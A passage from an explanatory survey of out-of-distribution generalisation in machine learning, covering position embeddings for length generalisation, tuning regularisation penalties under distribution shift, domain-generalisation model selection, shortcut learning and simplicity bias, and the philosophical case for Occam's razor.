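*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* treats longer problems as problems with more dimensions. Adding five-digit numbers involves two more pairs of digits than adding three-digit numbers, and these extra pairs stay constant in the shorter problems. A minimum-degree learner ignores these constant inputs, so it gets the longer sums wrong.

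Building in the right structure can avoid this. If the true function is 4·x1 + 3·x2 and x2 is always +1 in training, the minimum-degree interpolator is 4·x1 + 3, which is off by 6 when x2 is −1. But if the model receives only the weighted sum u = 0.8·x1 + 0.6·x2, the only linear function of u that fits the training data is 5u, which equals the true function. The paper's version of this example also gives the model a second sum, 0.6·x1 − 0.8·x2. A direct calculation suggests that the simplest fit is then 4·x1 + 3 again, because the two sums are a rotation of the original inputs and a rotation doesn't change the sum of squared coefficients.

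Position embeddings can supply this kind of structure in a transformer. The paper analyses a simplified attention model whose output at position n is a weighted sum of the inputs up to n. With absolute embeddings, each pair of positions has its own weight, and weights that training never uses are zero at the end of training. With relative embeddings, the weight depends only on the distance between the two positions.

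Suppose the task is to copy the input from three places earlier, and the training strings have at most five positions. At position 10, the model with absolute embeddings outputs zero. The model with relative embeddings copies correctly, because training has set its weight for distance three. It would fail if the rule used a distance of five or more, because no two positions in the training strings are that far apart.

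Even relative distances aren't enough when the numbers in a sum have different lengths, as in "1 + 1234 =". The paper therefore proposes an embedding, RPE-Square, that compares how far each digit is from markers such as "+" and "=". It compares two models trained on sums of up to four digits in this format, with the digits in reverse order, one using ordinary relative embeddings and the other using RPE-Square. Only the RPE-Square model succeeded on five-digit sums, and it became nearly perfect after 200,000 training steps. On a copying task with training lengths of one to five, again only the RPE-Square model worked on lengths six to ten.

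## Setting the strength of the preference without target data

In the theorem for a fixed simplicity gap, λ depends on B0 and Δ, but a learner with only source data usually knows neither. In practice, people train a model at each of several penalty strengths and keep the one that scores best on held-out source examples. This works well when the target is the same as the source. Under a shift, however, a feature that helps on the source raises this score even if relying on it will hurt performance on the target.

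### The best penalty depends on the target

Even without a shift, the best penalty depends on quantities the learner doesn't know. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, study ridge regression, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ times the sum of squared weights. Their equation for the best λ contains the noise variance and the true weights, which they estimate with one or two preliminary regressions. On synthetic data, the resulting λ gave close to the lowest possible error. However, they only consider error on the source distribution.

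Redoing their calculation for a different target shows how much the answer can change. Suppose there are 100 training examples with noise of variance 1, and two uncorrelated features with mean 0, variance 1 and true weights of 1 and 0.1. If the features have variances t1 and t2 on the target, the penalty with the lowest expected target error is

λ = (t1 + t2) / (t1 + 0.01·t2).

With no shift, this gives 1.98. If the variance of the second feature rises to 100, it gives 50.5, because errors in that feature's small weight matter much more. Raising λ from 1.98 to 50.5 reduces the expected excess squared error on the target from 0.97 to 0.67, but increases it on the source from 0.020 to 0.123. Tuning λ on held-out source data would therefore select the smaller penalty, which is worse for the target. A shift can also lower the best λ, which would be 1 if only the first feature varied on the target.

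### Predicting income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues varied the penalty in an experiment with a real shift. They used the US Census Bureau's 2024 American Community Survey to predict whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The source was 81,451 people in California and the target was 58,797 people in Texas, all in the 30 occupations most common in the Californian data. Turning each category into a yes/no column gave 711 columns. Of these, 287 came from the features the benchmark normally uses to predict income, and the rest came from the features for its other tasks, such as predicting travel time.

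The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero. Aaronson and colleagues tried 17 penalty strengths, each on five random splits of the Californians into 80% for training and 20% for validation. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on people above $50,000 and the accuracy on everyone else. Here are some of the results, from the strongest penalty to the weakest:

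| Average number of features used | California, validation | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8245 | 0.8172 |
| 42 | 0.8629 | 0.8544 |
| 75 | 0.8742 | 0.8667 |
| 102 | 0.8754 | 0.8681 |
| 164 | 0.8762 | 0.8679 |
| 311 | 0.8772 | 0.8654 |
| 449 | 0.8773 | 0.8624 |
| 604 | 0.8772 | 0.8542 |
| 672 | 0.8767 | 0.8289 |
| 702 | 0.8763 | 0.7729 |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 102 features. With 702 features, it is 9.5 percentage points lower, while validation accuracy in California is 0.09 points higher. Someone with only Californian data would see almost no difference between the 102-feature and 702-feature models.

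Aaronson and colleagues don't identify the columns that caused the fall. Place of birth is a plausible candidate, since it is one of the features and far more Texans than Californians were born in Texas.

The number of features can't be the whole explanation. Performance in Texas drops by only 0.6 points when the number of features rises from 102 to 449, but by 5.6 points when it rises from 672 to 702. A weaker penalty also lets the weights grow, and large weights on a few unreliable columns may cause most of the drop where the penalty is weakest. Refitting each selected set of features with the same weak penalty would help to separate the two effects.

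### Choosing a penalty from the Californian scores

Aaronson and colleagues didn't propose a rule for choosing the penalty, but their results show what some common rules would have chosen:

| Rule | Features used | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Highest validation score | 449 | 0.8624 |
| Simplest model within one standard error of the highest score | 311 | 0.8654 |
| Simplest model within one standard deviation of the highest score | 102 | 0.8681 |

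The highest validation score is 0.8773, with a standard deviation of 0.0019 across the five splits. One standard deviation below it is 0.8754, which matches the score of the 102-feature model to four decimal places. If that model's unrounded score is slightly below the threshold, the rule would choose the 164-feature model instead, which did almost as well in Texas. Using the standard error (0.0019/√5, or about 0.0008) instead of the standard deviation raises the threshold to about 0.8765, and the simplest model above that has 311 features.

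Ordinary validation avoids most of the loss. The model it selects scores 0.6 points below the best model on Texas, but 9.0 points above the model with the weakest penalty. The selection was close, though, because the selected model and the one with the weakest penalty differ by only 0.001 in their Californian scores.

The rule based on the standard deviation did best because its wide tolerance favoured simplicity more strongly than the Californian data could justify. Each validation set contains about 16,290 people, so random variation in who is included would make a score vary by about 0.0026, enough to explain the whole standard deviation of 0.0019. A validation set with many hard cases lowers the scores of all the models together, so comparing models within each split would remove much of this noise. That would justify a narrower tolerance, which would usually lead to a model with more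 features. If the true model had relied on many weak features, the wide tolerance would have discarded useful ones.

The experiment covers one task, one kind of model and one pair of states. The five splits reshuffle the same Californians and use the same Texans, so the small differences between splits don't show how much the result would vary with another target. Finding a rule that works is also easy once you have seen the Texas scores. Aaronson and colleagues say only that the experiment illustrates an association between sparsity and OOD performance.

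### Measuring how far the features shift

Aaronson and colleagues also measured how much each column's distribution differs between the states, using the total variation distance. For a yes/no column, this is the difference between its frequencies in the two states. If a category covers 3% of Californians and 10% of Texans, the distance is 0.07. For each penalty, they recorded the largest distance among the columns with nonzero weights. This maximum rises at around 100 features, close to where Texas accuracy starts to fall.

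The calculation requires the Texans' features, though not their incomes, so it can't be done with source data alone. Someone with unlabelled target data could use the calculation as a warning and examine any strongly shifted column before including it in the model.

The calculation compares one feature at a time, so it doesn't verify the sparse theorem's condition. The maximum also ignores the size of the weights, so a column with a negligible weight counts as much as the most important one. Once the most shifted column has entered the model, the maximum can't rise, even if accuracy continues to fall.

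A large distance isn't always a reason to drop a feature. If income depends on age in the same way in both states, a good model needs age even if Texans are younger on average.

### Several training environments

Data from several sources can reveal some of what shifts. Domain generalisation is the problem of training on several distributions, called domains, and predicting well on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argued that a method for this problem is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. They compared three ways to choose:

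- Pooled validation holds out some examples from every training domain and picks the model with the best accuracy on all of them together. This assumes that the target resembles the training data.
- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains without one of the domains, tests on that domain, and repeats this for each domain in turn. This assumes that the training domains and the target are draws from a common distribution over domains.
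- Oracle selection uses labelled data from the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to run a benchmark.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" compares nine methods on seven collections of images, using 45,900 trained networks. Plain training, which minimises the average loss over all the training domains, matched or beat the specialised methods when carefully implemented.

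Pooled validation and leave-one-domain-out validation can both lead us to choose a model that relies on a spurious feature. Suppose the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time in every domain, while its colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the target. In pooled validation, a model that uses colour has an average accuracy of 85%, so we would choose it over one that uses shape. Leave-one-domain-out validation gives the same 85%, because a model that learns to use colour in one training domain also does well in the other.

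If colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 50% in the other, its average would be only 70%, and both methods would prefer shape. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) similarly attribute the success of plain training to training domains that differ enough from each other. They tested this only on synthetic data.

In 2021, Ye, Xie and colleagues, in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proposed choosing the model with the highest value of

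A − r0·V,

where A is validation accuracy and V measures how much the network's internal features vary between training domains. For each feature and each class, they find the largest total variation distance between any two training domains. They take the largest of these values over the classes and then average over the features.

In the digit example, V is 0 for shape and 0.1 for colour, so the criterion prefers shape only if r0 is above 1. Ye and colleagues estimate r0 as the standard deviation of A divided by that of V, computed over the models whose accuracy is within 10 points of the best. The choice between two models can therefore depend on which other models were trained.

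Ye and colleagues selected from 200 trained models for each choice of target. The criterion gave higher average target accuracy than pooled validation on three image benchmarks, by 1.66, 1.00 and 0.63 percentage points.

### Recent tests of selection rules

In *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, Zaveri (2026) tested a selection rule on benchmarks that had not been used to design it. He trained networks with 64 combinations of six settings, including weight decay. The rule keeps the 16 combinations with the best pooled validation scores, then chooses the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out accuracy minus the standard deviation between domains.

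Zaveri designed the rule using target results from two benchmarks, fixed it, and then applied it to 14 targets from two others. Compared with pooled validation, the rule changed balanced accuracy by +0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine, even though its choice had the better robustness score on the training domains for all 14. It did worse in all six cases where it chose a combination that pooled validation ranked between 9th and 16th.

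Random variation makes small gains hard to detect. When Zaveri retrained the same combination with different random seeds, the typical standard deviation of target accuracy was 2.3 points on one benchmark and 1.2 on the other. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of weight decay, because all six settings varied together.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to versions of a network saved during training in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They kept the versions within 0.5 points of the best source accuracy and chose the one whose predicted probabilities were most reliable on source data. Over 360 training runs, the predicted probabilities on the target improved. Target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the 95% interval (−0.06 to +0.50) includes zero.

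The accuracy limit was essential. When Liu and colleagues removed it and minimised one measure of calibration error, they ended up with the untrained network in 94.4% of runs on one benchmark, with an average target accuracy of 2.55%. A preference for simplicity needs a similar limit to rule out simple but inaccurate models, such as one that labels every photo "dog".

Liu and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on source data can always choose the most accurate model if the target is unrestricted. The source data are the same whichever model is most accurate on the target, as in the thought experiment with two worlds.

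Pooled validation can still be a good guide when the shifts are milder. On the two benchmarks that Zaveri used for design, the rank correlation between pooled validation scores and target accuracy averaged 0.81 and 0.94. But *Neural Coherence* (2025), which compared models trained on different mixtures of datasets, concludes that one can't know in advance whether such a correlation will hold.

For ridge regression, it is clearer how to use several domains. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) study groups of data whose inputs differ but which follow the same linear law. They show that if the true weights are random, one model trained on all the data with the best penalty always beats an ensemble of models trained on separate groups, even when each of those models has its own best penalty.

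Methods that compare domains cannot be used when there is only one training domain. *PEER pressure* (2025) therefore follows earlier work in tuning its settings on the target test set. This can give higher accuracy than a user without target labels could expect. *PEER pressure* also reports results using a validation set made by altering source images. Such a set can guide the choice of penalty only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real shift.

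## When the simplest model that fits is the wrong one

No choice of λ helps if a wrong model fits the source and is simpler than the true one. The usual example is Waterbirds, an image set that combines birds from one photo collection with backgrounds from another. *Controlling Dependence in Implicit Generative Models via Spread Mutual Information* (2026) gives its size as 4,795 training images and 5,794 test images. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and most of the water birds in the training images have water behind them. A network can do well in training by recognising water, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn.

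### Recovering the wrong model

Ge and colleagues assume that the true model is the simplest source-compatible one. Without this assumption, their proof still leads to the simplest source-compatible model, even if that model is wrong, because it rules out other models by comparing training losses and values of R, neither of which depends on the target.

In the one-parameter example, the source mean is (β − 2)² and the target mean is β, so β = 1 and β = 3 produce the same source data. Suppose the true value is β = 3 and the learner uses R = β². R is 8 lower at β = 1 than at β = 3, so as the source data grows, the learner becomes more certain to select a value near 1. Its prediction for the target then approaches 1 instead of 3, and its excess risk approaches 2.

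*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the true rule on every training input and has a shorter description. In one of its examples, the true rule accepts strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If the training strings had at most three bits, the only such string would be 01, so the rule "accept only 01" would fit all the data but reject every longer string that it should accept.

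Spurious features in real data are usually less reliable than this, since some water birds stand on land. The true rule then fits the source data better than the shortcut does, so a learner with enough data ought to choose it, but networks often use the shortcut anyway.

### Networks that ignore the harder features

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each feature had a known complexity. They defined a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class lies above zero and the other below. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes occupy five alternating bands along a line, so the boundary needs four pieces.

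One of their datasets had 50 features, of which one was linear and 49 were 5-slabs. Any one of the 50 could predict the label perfectly. To find out which features a trained network relied on, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with a value from another example. Doing this to the linear feature reduced the network to guessing, with an AUC of 0.5 (1.0 is a perfect score). Doing it to the other 49 features together left the AUC at 1.0, so the network was relying only on the linear feature.

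The network was able to learn 5-slabs. In another dataset, where the simplest feature was a 5-slab and the rest were 7-slabs, it relied on the 5-slab alone.

Shah and colleagues also made the linear feature less reliable by moving 10% of the examples into an ambiguous zone. The best linear rule then scores 95%, while a rule that uses the slabs can still score 100%. The networks continued to rely exclusively on the linear feature, so simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. Adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) and ordinary ensembles did not fix this problem.

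*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the true label is −x1·x2. The coordinate x3 equals the label except in a fraction q of examples. Without x3, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which updates the weights on one small batch at a time) learns the true rule from about d(log d)^c examples, where c is a constant.

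When x3 is present and q shrinks faster than 1/log d, about the same number of examples isn't enough. The network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where x3 agrees with the label and 0% on those where it doesn't. The weights on x3 grow exponentially at first. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples have little further effect on the weights, and examples where x3 disagrees with the label are too rare for the network to learn the product from them.

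The theorem covers a training run of a particular length, so it doesn't exclude a later recovery. When q stays constant as d grows, LaBonte and Muthukumar give preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, though it never forgets x3. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes how this could happen. Once the network has fully learned the shortcut, examples that fit the shortcut produce weak gradients, so the exceptions account for a larger share of the remaining gradient.

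In other experiments, simplicity bias helped. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on digit images containing a spurious pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

*A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the strength of simplicity bias while fine-tuning CLIP. Stronger bias improved results on ordinary test data and under shift. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera photos, average accuracy rose by a relative 4.8%, 9.9% and 4.8% for three versions of the model. Zhang and colleagues' results for CLIP agree with this, though their penalty didn't help when the shortcut predicted the training labels perfectly.

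### Learning as a two-part code

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of which feature a network will use, and the answer depends on the amount of data. It treats learning as compression. A sender has to transmit the labels of N examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first transmits a model, which takes L bits. Each label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that label, so labels the model predicts well take few bits.

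The expected total is

L + N·(H + D).

Here H is the randomness in the labels that no model can predict, and D is the number of extra bits the sender needs per label because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. H is the same for every model, so the best model has the lowest L + N·D. With little data, L matters most and a crude but short model is best, but D matters more as N grows.

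Dividing the total by N gives the average loss plus L/N. The two-part code is therefore a case of regularised maximum likelihood, with code length in bits as R and λ = 1/N.

Suppose the rule "water in the background means a water bird" takes 10 bits to describe and gets 5% of labels wrong, while the true rule takes 500 bits and gets none wrong. If the shortcut assigns 95% probability to the label it predicts, encoding a label takes 0.074 bits when the prediction is right and 4.32 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.2864 bits. The total code length for N examples is then 10 + 0.2864·N bits with the shortcut and 500 bits with the true rule. These are equal at N = 490/0.2864, or about 1,711, and the true rule gives the shorter code only when there are more examples than that.

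Changing the shortcut's error rate moves the switch:

| Labels the shortcut gets wrong | Examples needed before the true rule wins | Exceptions among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 679 | 136 |
| 5% | 1,711 | 86 |
| 1% | 6,065 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 42,953 | 43 |
| 0% | no number is enough | 0 |

The number of exceptions varies only by a factor of about three, even though the number of examples varies enormously. If the shortcut makes no errors in training, its code stays 490 bits shorter no matter how much source data there is.

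The number of examples needed also depends on the strength of the penalty, λ. In Ge and colleagues' theorem, λ shrinks roughly as 1/√N rather than 1/N. With λ = 1/√N and the 5% shortcut, the learner would choose the true rule only after about 2.9 million examples.

### More data can bring in a worse feature

In the bird example, the true rule is also the most accurate one on the source. Marty and colleagues also consider a case where a complicated rule that works only on the source is more accurate there than the rule that carries over to the target. A network with enough data will then stop using the rule that carries over.

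They built images with both problems from a large set of handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is at least 5, and random noise flips some of the labels. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In the first, the digit is green for label 0 and red for label 1, and in the second the colours are reversed. A column of pixels at the edge holds a watermark, which comes from a different list of patterns in each environment.

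Colour alone is an easy but unreliable clue, because its relation to the label depends on the environment. A network that memorises the watermarks can identify the environment and then predict the label from the colour without error, even when noise has flipped the label. This strategy fails on new watermarks.

Suppose the colour rule takes 10 bits to describe and gets 25% of labels wrong, the digit rule takes 500 bits and gets 15% wrong, and the watermark rule, which also uses colour, takes 5,000 bits and gets none wrong. Correcting the errors then takes 0.811, 0.610 and 0 bits per label. Ignoring rules that combine colour and digit, the colour rule gives the shortest total code up to about 2,430 examples, the digit rule from there to about 7,380, and the watermark rule after that. If the watermark rule needed fewer than about 1,980 bits, the digit rule wouldn't be the best at any sample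 size.

Within such a window, simplicity bias keeps the network from relying on the watermarks, and Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can act as regularisation. This would be hard to apply with source data alone, because accuracy on held-out source examples keeps rising when the network switches from using digits to using watermarks, so it doesn't show that the window has ended.

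### Testing the prediction

To compare the theory with real networks, Marty and colleagues measured L for each feature. They shuffled all the other features so that only that one was informative, and trained networks on larger and larger samples. L is the total excess loss these networks had on the next examples, compared with the final network. If the excess loss were 0.9 bits on each of the first 100 examples and zero afterwards, L would be 90 bits. A feature is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples.

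They then trained networks with two hidden layers on the full images at many sample sizes. They shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They counted the network as having switched when the drop from shuffling one feature became larger than the drop from shuffling the other.

Networks used colour on small samples and the digit on larger ones when there was no label noise and the colour rule was wrong 25% of the time. With 15% label noise, balanced environments and 50 watermarks in each list, they relied on the digit most at intermediate sample sizes, then switched to the watermark as samples grew. Making the colour less reliable caused the switch from colour to digit to happen at smaller sample sizes, while lengthening the watermark lists caused the switch from digit to watermark to happen at larger ones.

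Across all settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a jump because it covers only models that use one kind of feature at a time.

The agreement is impressive, but L is estimated from networks of the same kind as those whose behaviour it predicts. The experiment supports the claim that how fast a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present. It doesn't show that the preferred feature is simpler in an independent sense, such as program length. Estimating L also requires training many networks from scratch, so the test used small networks and small images.

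### More exceptions and more environments

The most direct remedy is to collect data that contradict the shortcut. Suppose ten of 1,000 images show a bird on the wrong background. At that rate of exceptions, it takes 6,065 images for the true rule in the earlier example to have the shorter code. Adding 100 images of birds on the wrong background would give 110 exceptions among 1,100 images. The shortcut's code would then take about 526 bits, against 500 for the true rule. But someone has to know what the shortcut is before they can look for exceptions to it.

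Training data from several environments can help even when nobody has identified the shortcut. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes one remedy, invariant risk minimisation, which requires a single classifier to be optimal in every training environment. In the earlier example of coloured digits, the best classifier based on colour should be 90% confident in one environment and 80% confident in the other, so no colour classifier is optimal in both. A classifier based on shape is optimal in both, even though it is less accurate on average.

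If colour were equally reliable in both domains, the requirement would not rule it out. Such methods also have a weak record in practice, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark showed.

### Keeping several hypotheses

An ensemble doesn't help if every member learns the same simple feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models to differ from each other, so that some had to find more complex patterns. They reported improved results on biased image data and across visual domains. But the models all fit the source data, so choosing among them remains a problem. Teney and colleagues say that OOD generalisation needs information beyond ordinary training examples, such as several environments or counterfactual examples.

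Unlabelled target data can supply some of that information. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network to target inputs as they arrive, usually by minimising the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that entropy doesn't depend on whether a prediction is correct. A network that is 99% sure of "water bird" has the same entropy as one 99% sure of "land bird". When they ran an existing method, DeYO, with five random seeds on blurred photos, the final entropy was always between 0.241 and 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%.

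Their own method, published in July 2026, keeps three copies of the network's normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals between layers. It adapts all three and combines their predictions. In the best version, a penalty discourages the copies from responding to the same changes in the input. These are the average accuracies on target data:

| Test data | DeYO | Three copies | Three copies with the penalty |
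|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST (digits with a spurious colour) | 76.88% | 79.21% | 81.33% |
| Waterbirds | 86.47% | 87.87% | 89.21% |
| ImageNet-R | 46.70% | 48.82% | 51.34% |
| VisDA-2021 (images from several visual domains) | 45.41% | 45.81% | 48.46% |

On the two datasets with spurious features, about half of the gain came from using three copies and the rest from pushing them apart. Average accuracy doesn't measure how much of the improvement on Waterbirds came from birds on unusual backgrounds.

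The new method isn't always the best. On a mixture of 15 kinds of image corruption, it scored 34.36% with a ResNet-50, while an older method called SAR scored 38.12%. With a vision transformer, the new method was ahead, at 61.36% against 57.78%. Keeping three copies also roughly triples the computation needed to make predictions.

### Penalising the simplest feature

Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, hypothesise that the spurious features in many datasets are simple features that still predict the label. They first train a simple model, which should pick up these features. They then train the final model with a penalty on the conditional mutual information between the two models' outputs, which measures how much one output reveals about the other once the label is known.

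On images of water birds alone, a model that recognises birds gives the same answer whatever the background, so its output carries no information about the simple model's output. If the model uses the background instead, it repeats the simple model's answers and incurs the penalty. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the penalty reduces reliance on spurious features in certain settings, and they report better OOD generalisation and subgroup results.

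If the shortcut is wrong on 5% of the examples in each class, a model that copies it incurs a penalty of 0.286 bits. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, the label determines the simple model's output. The penalty is then zero for every model, so it can't distinguish the shortcut from the true rule.

The penalty can also do harm when the simple feature is the right one. In the digit example with 15% label noise, a simple model might learn the digit rule. Penalising agreement with that model would push the final network towards the watermarks.

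### Why should the truth be simple?

These remedies and the theorem of Ge and colleagues both depend on the true model being simpler than its rivals. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that learning theory gives no reason to expect this. The theory does justify preferring simple classes of models, meaning classes with a low VC dimension or a low value on a similar measure of capacity. To get a guarantee, a learner must either use such a class or, if its class is complex, accept a worse fit to the training data by choosing a model from a simpler subclass. This keeps training error close to test error whether or not the world is simple, but both errors can still be high, because a simple class may contain only bad models.

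Modern networks can generalise even when training can reach a large class of functions. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and others found that standard image networks could fit random labels almost perfectly, so this class must be large. The same networks did well on new images when trained on the correct labels. A common explanation is that training selects a simple model from all those that fit perfectly.

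Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation shifts from simple classes to simple individual models. They know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to generalisation as the classical theorems do for classes. In their view, researchers call a property such as low norm or smoothness "simplicity" and rely on that name in place of a theorem. An individual model's simplicity also depends on the language used to describe it, as with "grue". Even counting parameters is unreliable, since the class of functions sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension.

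Some bounds do apply to individual models. PAC-Bayes compression bounds, for example, give meaningful error guarantees for large networks that compress well. But Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance, which is itself an assumption about the problem. The theorem of Ge and colleagues also relies on an assumption about the problem, in its premise about the true model.

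The boldest defence of such an assumption is that the world itself is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a principle, proposed by the philosopher E. K. Chen in 2025, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing deeper can justify the principle, but argues that reasoning from experience has to start from some fundamental principle and that this one is a good candidate.

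Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe so general a claim as that the world is simple. They add that the success of machine learning can't serve as evidence for the claim here, because the claim is supposed to explain that success. Simple physical laws also don't guarantee that the correct labelling rule is the simplest one. The Waterbirds images obey the laws of physics, however simple those are, but "water in the background" is still a simpler rule than any description of a water bird.

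A second defence is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns for a network to find. That may explain success on test data from the same collection. However, people also built the Waterbirds dataset, and they left a simple but misleading pattern in it, in which the background predicts the type of bird.

The most modest way to defend simplicity is one domain at a time. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Batterman and Woodward (2025) trace the success of deep networks on photographs to particular statistical regularities in natural images. Teney and others (2025) argue that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but unsuitable for tasks such as learning from tables. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this approach as a retreat because it gives up on a general principle and because the right bias for a given domain may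 not be towards simplicity.

For someone with a particular task, though, a local claim has the advantage that evidence can refute it. Given images in which birds and backgrounds vary independently, one could measure how many examples a network needs to learn each, as Marty and colleagues did for digits and colours. If the background needed fewer examples, that would be a reason not to trust the simplest model that fits. This test requires someone to have already identified the background as a separate feature.
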